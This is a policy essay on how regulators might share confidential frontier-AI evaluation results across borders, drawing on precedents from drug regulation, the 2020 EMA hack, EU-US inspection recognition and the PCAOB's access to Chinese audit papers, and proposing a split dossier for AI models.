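The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, has protected drug companies' test data since 1995. Article 39.3 covers undisclosed data that a government requires before approving a drug that contains a new chemical. The government must protect the data against "unfair commercial use". It must also keep the data secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

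The United States and the EU go further by granting data exclusivity. For a fixed period, the regulator may not use one company's trial results to approve another company's copy of the drug. The period is five years for most new drugs in the United States and eight in the EU. Article 39.3 doesn't mention any period, and many developing countries argue that it forbids only dishonest uses of the data.

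Data exclusivity still helps a drug company after a leak, since a competitor that has read the trial results can't use them to get a copy approved. AI developers have no comparable protection. A court might stop a company from selling a stolen model, but an intelligence service can use the model without selling it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may show confidential business information to foreign regulators that promise in writing to protect it. But it normally needs the company's written permission to share manufacturing secrets, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015). The FDA can make an exception for a foreign scientist who visits its premises for a joint review, signs a confidentiality promise and has no disqualifying financial interest. It must keep physical control of the papers, much as a developer would in a supervised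 inspection room.

In 2012 Congress added another route, now in section 379 of title 21 of the U.S. Code. The head of the FDA or the health secretary must first certify that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The FDA can then share secrets from a factory inspection if the foreign government could obtain them anyway and will use them only for "civil regulatory purposes". It can also share secrets about a drug that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. The FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) names 20 groups of senior officials who may approve such disclosures and bars them from delegating that power.

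Congress could copy this law for AI almost word for word. The AI Office might well earn a certificate if it improved and documented its security. A Chinese regulator would not earn one, because the United States could never check that only civil regulators were using the information.

A developer must also consider what a regulator may publish. Since 2015 the European Medicines Agency's policy has been to publish the clinical reports behind its decisions, although it suspended publication for most medicines between 2018 and 2023. Companies can propose deletions. People can also request documents under the EU's freedom of information law, and PTC Therapeutics, a US company, went to court to stop the agency from releasing a trial report on its drug for a muscle-wasting disease.

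PTC argued that such reports are presumptively confidential. On 22 January 2020 the EU's highest court disagreed. It held that a company must explain specifically how releasing the information would harm its commercial interests, and that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable. The agency had already blacked out some details of PTC's methods.

The same law applies to documents that the Commission holds about AI models. It has exceptions for public security and for investigations, so a request for a model's weights is unlikely to succeed. But a developer that marked every page of a safety report "confidential" might have trouble justifying that.

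### The hack of December 2020

On 9 December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which was then assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. The intruders had accessed documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application, and Moderna soon said that they had accessed some of its documents too.

In January 2021 some of the stolen files appeared online, including internal emails about the assessment. The agency said the thieves had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. In the emails, officials worried that batches from commercial production contained less intact RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, than batches used in the trials. The companies satisfied the agency on this point before it recommended approval on 21 December 2020.

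The agency did not publicly name a culprit. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in March 2021 that Russian intelligence was behind the theft and that Chinese spies had targeted the agency earlier in 2020. The newspaper said the Russian hackers were mainly interested in which countries were buying the Pfizer vaccine and how much they were buying. Russia denied involvement.

Nobody is known to have copied a vaccine from the files. Copying one would still have required a factory, scarce ingredients and skilled staff, whereas anyone who stole a model's weights from a regulator could use them as soon as they had the chips. The theft is good evidence that states will target a regulator, but a similar theft of weights would probably do more harm.

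A thief could also doctor a stolen test report, as happened with the emails, to make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A developer and regulator could guard against this by publishing a hash of each report when they sign it.

### Accepting each other's factory inspections

Drug regulators inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. The FDA and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong record.

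In 1998, the EU and the US signed an agreement to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully carried it out and revised it in 2017. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA could inspect to an equivalent standard. The FDA assessed the EU's national authorities one at a time and recognised the last of them, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. The assessments took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, and they ended 21 years after the two allies, whose rules were similar, signed the original agreement.

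The savings were modest. In 2019 the FDA cut its routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25 per cent, according to an FDA report quoted in the trade article *MRA*. European importers no longer have to retest each batch of most human medicines made in the United States if they can show that the tests took place there. *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* (Wechsler, 2017) reported that the FDA also hoped to free inspectors for the growing number of factories in China and India.

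The agreement is narrower than its name suggests. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes it as reliance on each other's "factual findings". The FDA reads the European reports and decides for itself whether to act. An FDA speaker cited by the data company Redica said the agency requested 235 such reports in 2020. Each side also makes its own decisions about approving medicines.

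Each side kept the right to inspect in the other's territory at any time and can decline a particular report. They left human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma for later. In October 2025, after a pilot programme, European authorities began to rely case by case on FDA inspections in other countries.

### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The United States refused to rely on China's supervision of auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the audit firms' working papers to see whether the firms checked the accounts properly. Many of the companies and their auditors were Chinese, and China kept the inspectors out for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

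Chinese officials wanted the Americans to rely on China's own inspections. The EU had accepted China's audit oversight as equivalent in 2011, but the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, insisted on seeing the audit papers itself. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years running. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

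On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed a protocol that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, read complete, unredacted working papers, and interview the firms' staff. Its inspectors could view some information, such as personal data, but not copy it. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, and in December the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time.

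They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. This shows why the board wanted to do its own inspections, though it doesn't prove that Chinese supervisors had been lenient, since inspectors find many faults elsewhere too.

China gave way when its companies stood to lose access to American investors. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have removed some of the most sensitive papers from the dispute. An AI developer could likewise keep its most secret model out of Europe and accept inspections of the others.

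The case is awkward for Washington if it asks Europe to take American AI tests on trust. The United States argued that investors needed an inspector answerable to them, whatever the home government said. The European Commission could make the same argument about people who use American models.

### A split dossier for a model

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to prepare two sets of documents, a full one for the AI Office and a shorter one for companies that build products on their models. This resembles the drug master file, which lets a supplier show its full recipe to the regulator while hiding it from the customer. But an AI developer may want to keep some secrets from a foreign regulator as well.

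A dossier for a frontier model would therefore need another part that stayed in the developer's country. It might look like this:

| Subject | Common part, for every regulator | Restricted part, for allied regulators | Home part, which stays in the developer's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version and hash of the weights | Standing instructions and settings | The weights |
| Training | Computing power and broad types of data | How the developer filtered out dangerous data | Full data recipe and training code |
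| Dangerous abilities | Which tests the developer ran | Scores, number of attempts and edited transcripts | Full transcripts and working attacks |
| Safeguards | What the model should refuse | How often the safeguards fail | Weaknesses the developer has not fixed |
| Security | Which attackers the defences should stop | Summary of an outside break-in test | Network plans and the full break-in report |

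The rules for master files would carry over fairly well to AI models. The regulator could ask the developer to move a fact into a part of the file that the regulator can read. Every allied regulator would get the same file, so they could compare findings. The developer would have to report any change to the model and issue a new version number. Under that rule, regulators would have known when Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with a better version under the same name.

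Suppose the European regulator in the earlier example wants to know whether the US model can break into company networks. The regulator reads in the restricted part that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts with its safeguards off. The code the model wrote is in the home part. The regulator does not need the code, but it needs some assurance that the transcripts support the score.

Some questions would depend much more on the home part. A frontier model resembles a biological drug, because its behaviour depends on its training in ways that test scores can't fully capture. To rule out a hidden behaviour, someone may have to examine the weights and the training data. If the regulator's own inspectors can't do this in a supervised room, the regulator has to rely on someone who can.

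A rival's regulator would get only the common part, but it would still learn which model it was dealing with and which dangers the developer had looked for.

### Relying on an American review

The US government seems the obvious reader for the home part of an American model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's executive order of 2 June, provides for a review before release. Officials design a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to provide such a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

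This review gives a foreign regulator little to rely on. It covers only cyber abilities, while the EU's AI Act also concerns risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The order creates no approval that Europe could recognise, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention foreign governments. The AI Office might learn that a review took place but not which tests the model passed.

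CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would be a better partner because, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), its voluntary tests cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks. But the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is struggling. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

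Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report of plans to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

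The missing reports matter most to a foreign regulator. The FDA can rely on an Italian inspector because it can read what the inspector found. The American centre could share its reports with allies in confidence, as drug inspectors do, but each ally would first have to assess whether the centre had the staff, methods and independence to produce them. Drug regulators took years to assess each other, even though their inspectorates were long established.

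### Testing together

Allies could avoid some of this by running the tests jointly. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. Each ran its own tests, and they published their findings together.

In November 2024 several governments formed a network of AI institutes, which the EU joined through the AI Office. For its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers put the same questions to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This makes reliance harder in practice, because a regulator that accepts another's score needs to know exactly how the other produced it. The exercise avoided the problem of secrecy because anyone could download the model.

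Joint testing involves a compromise between leaks and mistakes. Suppose that each institute that examines a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking its secrets and a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability:

| | One institute tests and two rely on it | All three test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 2 per cent | 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent |
| Chance that everyone misses the danger | 20 per cent | 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent |

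These figures are invented, and real institutes would miss some of the same problems, so testing three times would help less than it does here. Still, a sensible arrangement might have several institutes test remotely for dangerous abilities, where a mistake would do serious harm and a leak would do less, and have only one examine the training records.

Joint tests work only while the developers and the home government allow them. The British institute's reported exclusion from Mythos 5.1 shows how quickly a close partner can lose access. A rival could join a joint test of an open-weight model, which would let each side see how the other works without learning any model's secrets.

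### The auditors due by 31 December

The regulator could instead rely on a private auditor. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in a White House accord in September to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date they are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

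The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. The head of the White House's AI task force may also let the industry create its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies' promises.

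The staff of an American auditor, like an American expert appointed by the Commission, could normally read the home part of the dossier without a licence and send the AI Office only their conclusion. An order like the one of June 2026 might restrict even that.

The AI Office would need to know what the auditor had seen. A clean report from an audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels would do little to rule out deliberate concealment by the developer. The Office should also ask who chose the auditor, who can dismiss it, and whether it may report directly to a foreign regulator.

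Even with good answers, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them. Congress faced this problem with financial auditors in 2002, and the PCAOB exists to check them. Nobody yet inspects AI auditors in this way. A European regulator could ask to read an auditor's working papers at the auditor's American offices, just as American inspectors read Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong. Until it can read them, it should treat the audits as useful evidence but not as a substitute for its own tests.

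### A home government's stake in the result

A foreign regulator that relies on the home regulator assumes that both want to find the same faults. In medicine this is mostly true, because a dirty factory endangers American and European patients alike. An American AI tester likewise has strong reason to find out whether a model would help terrorists make a virus.

Their interests differ when an ability is useful to the home government. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, also breaks into foreign networks. If it found that a model was exceptionally good at attacking European equipment, it might prefer to keep this secret. The June order also states the aim of "global AI dominance", and an American company could lose foreign customers over a damaging test result. Europe and China would have similar conflicts of interest if they vouched for their own companies' models.

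Aviation shows how such trust can fail. Regulators around the world largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the agency had left much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. Europe continued to accept American certification, but it began to look more closely at the parts that mattered most for safety.

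### A product that keeps changing

Drugs are also easier for regulators to examine than AI models because they change less. The molecule in a pill is the same years after the trial, and the manufacturer must get approval for important changes. An AI developer can alter a model's weights, safeguards or tools in an afternoon.

Regulators also broadly agree that a drug should be tested against a placebo or an existing treatment, in enough patients to tell a real effect from chance. AI testers have no settled method, and their results can depend on something as simple as the token budget, so two honest institutes could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

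This objection is weaker against a split dossier than against reliance. The drug regulators agreed on a format without agreeing on every study, and AI regulators could do the same. Reliance would have to start with facts that require little judgement, such as whether the weights in two places have the same hash, or whether a developer ran a specified test with a specified budget. An accepted finding would also need to specify the model version, scaffolding and safeguards it covered, and lapse when the developer changed any of them.
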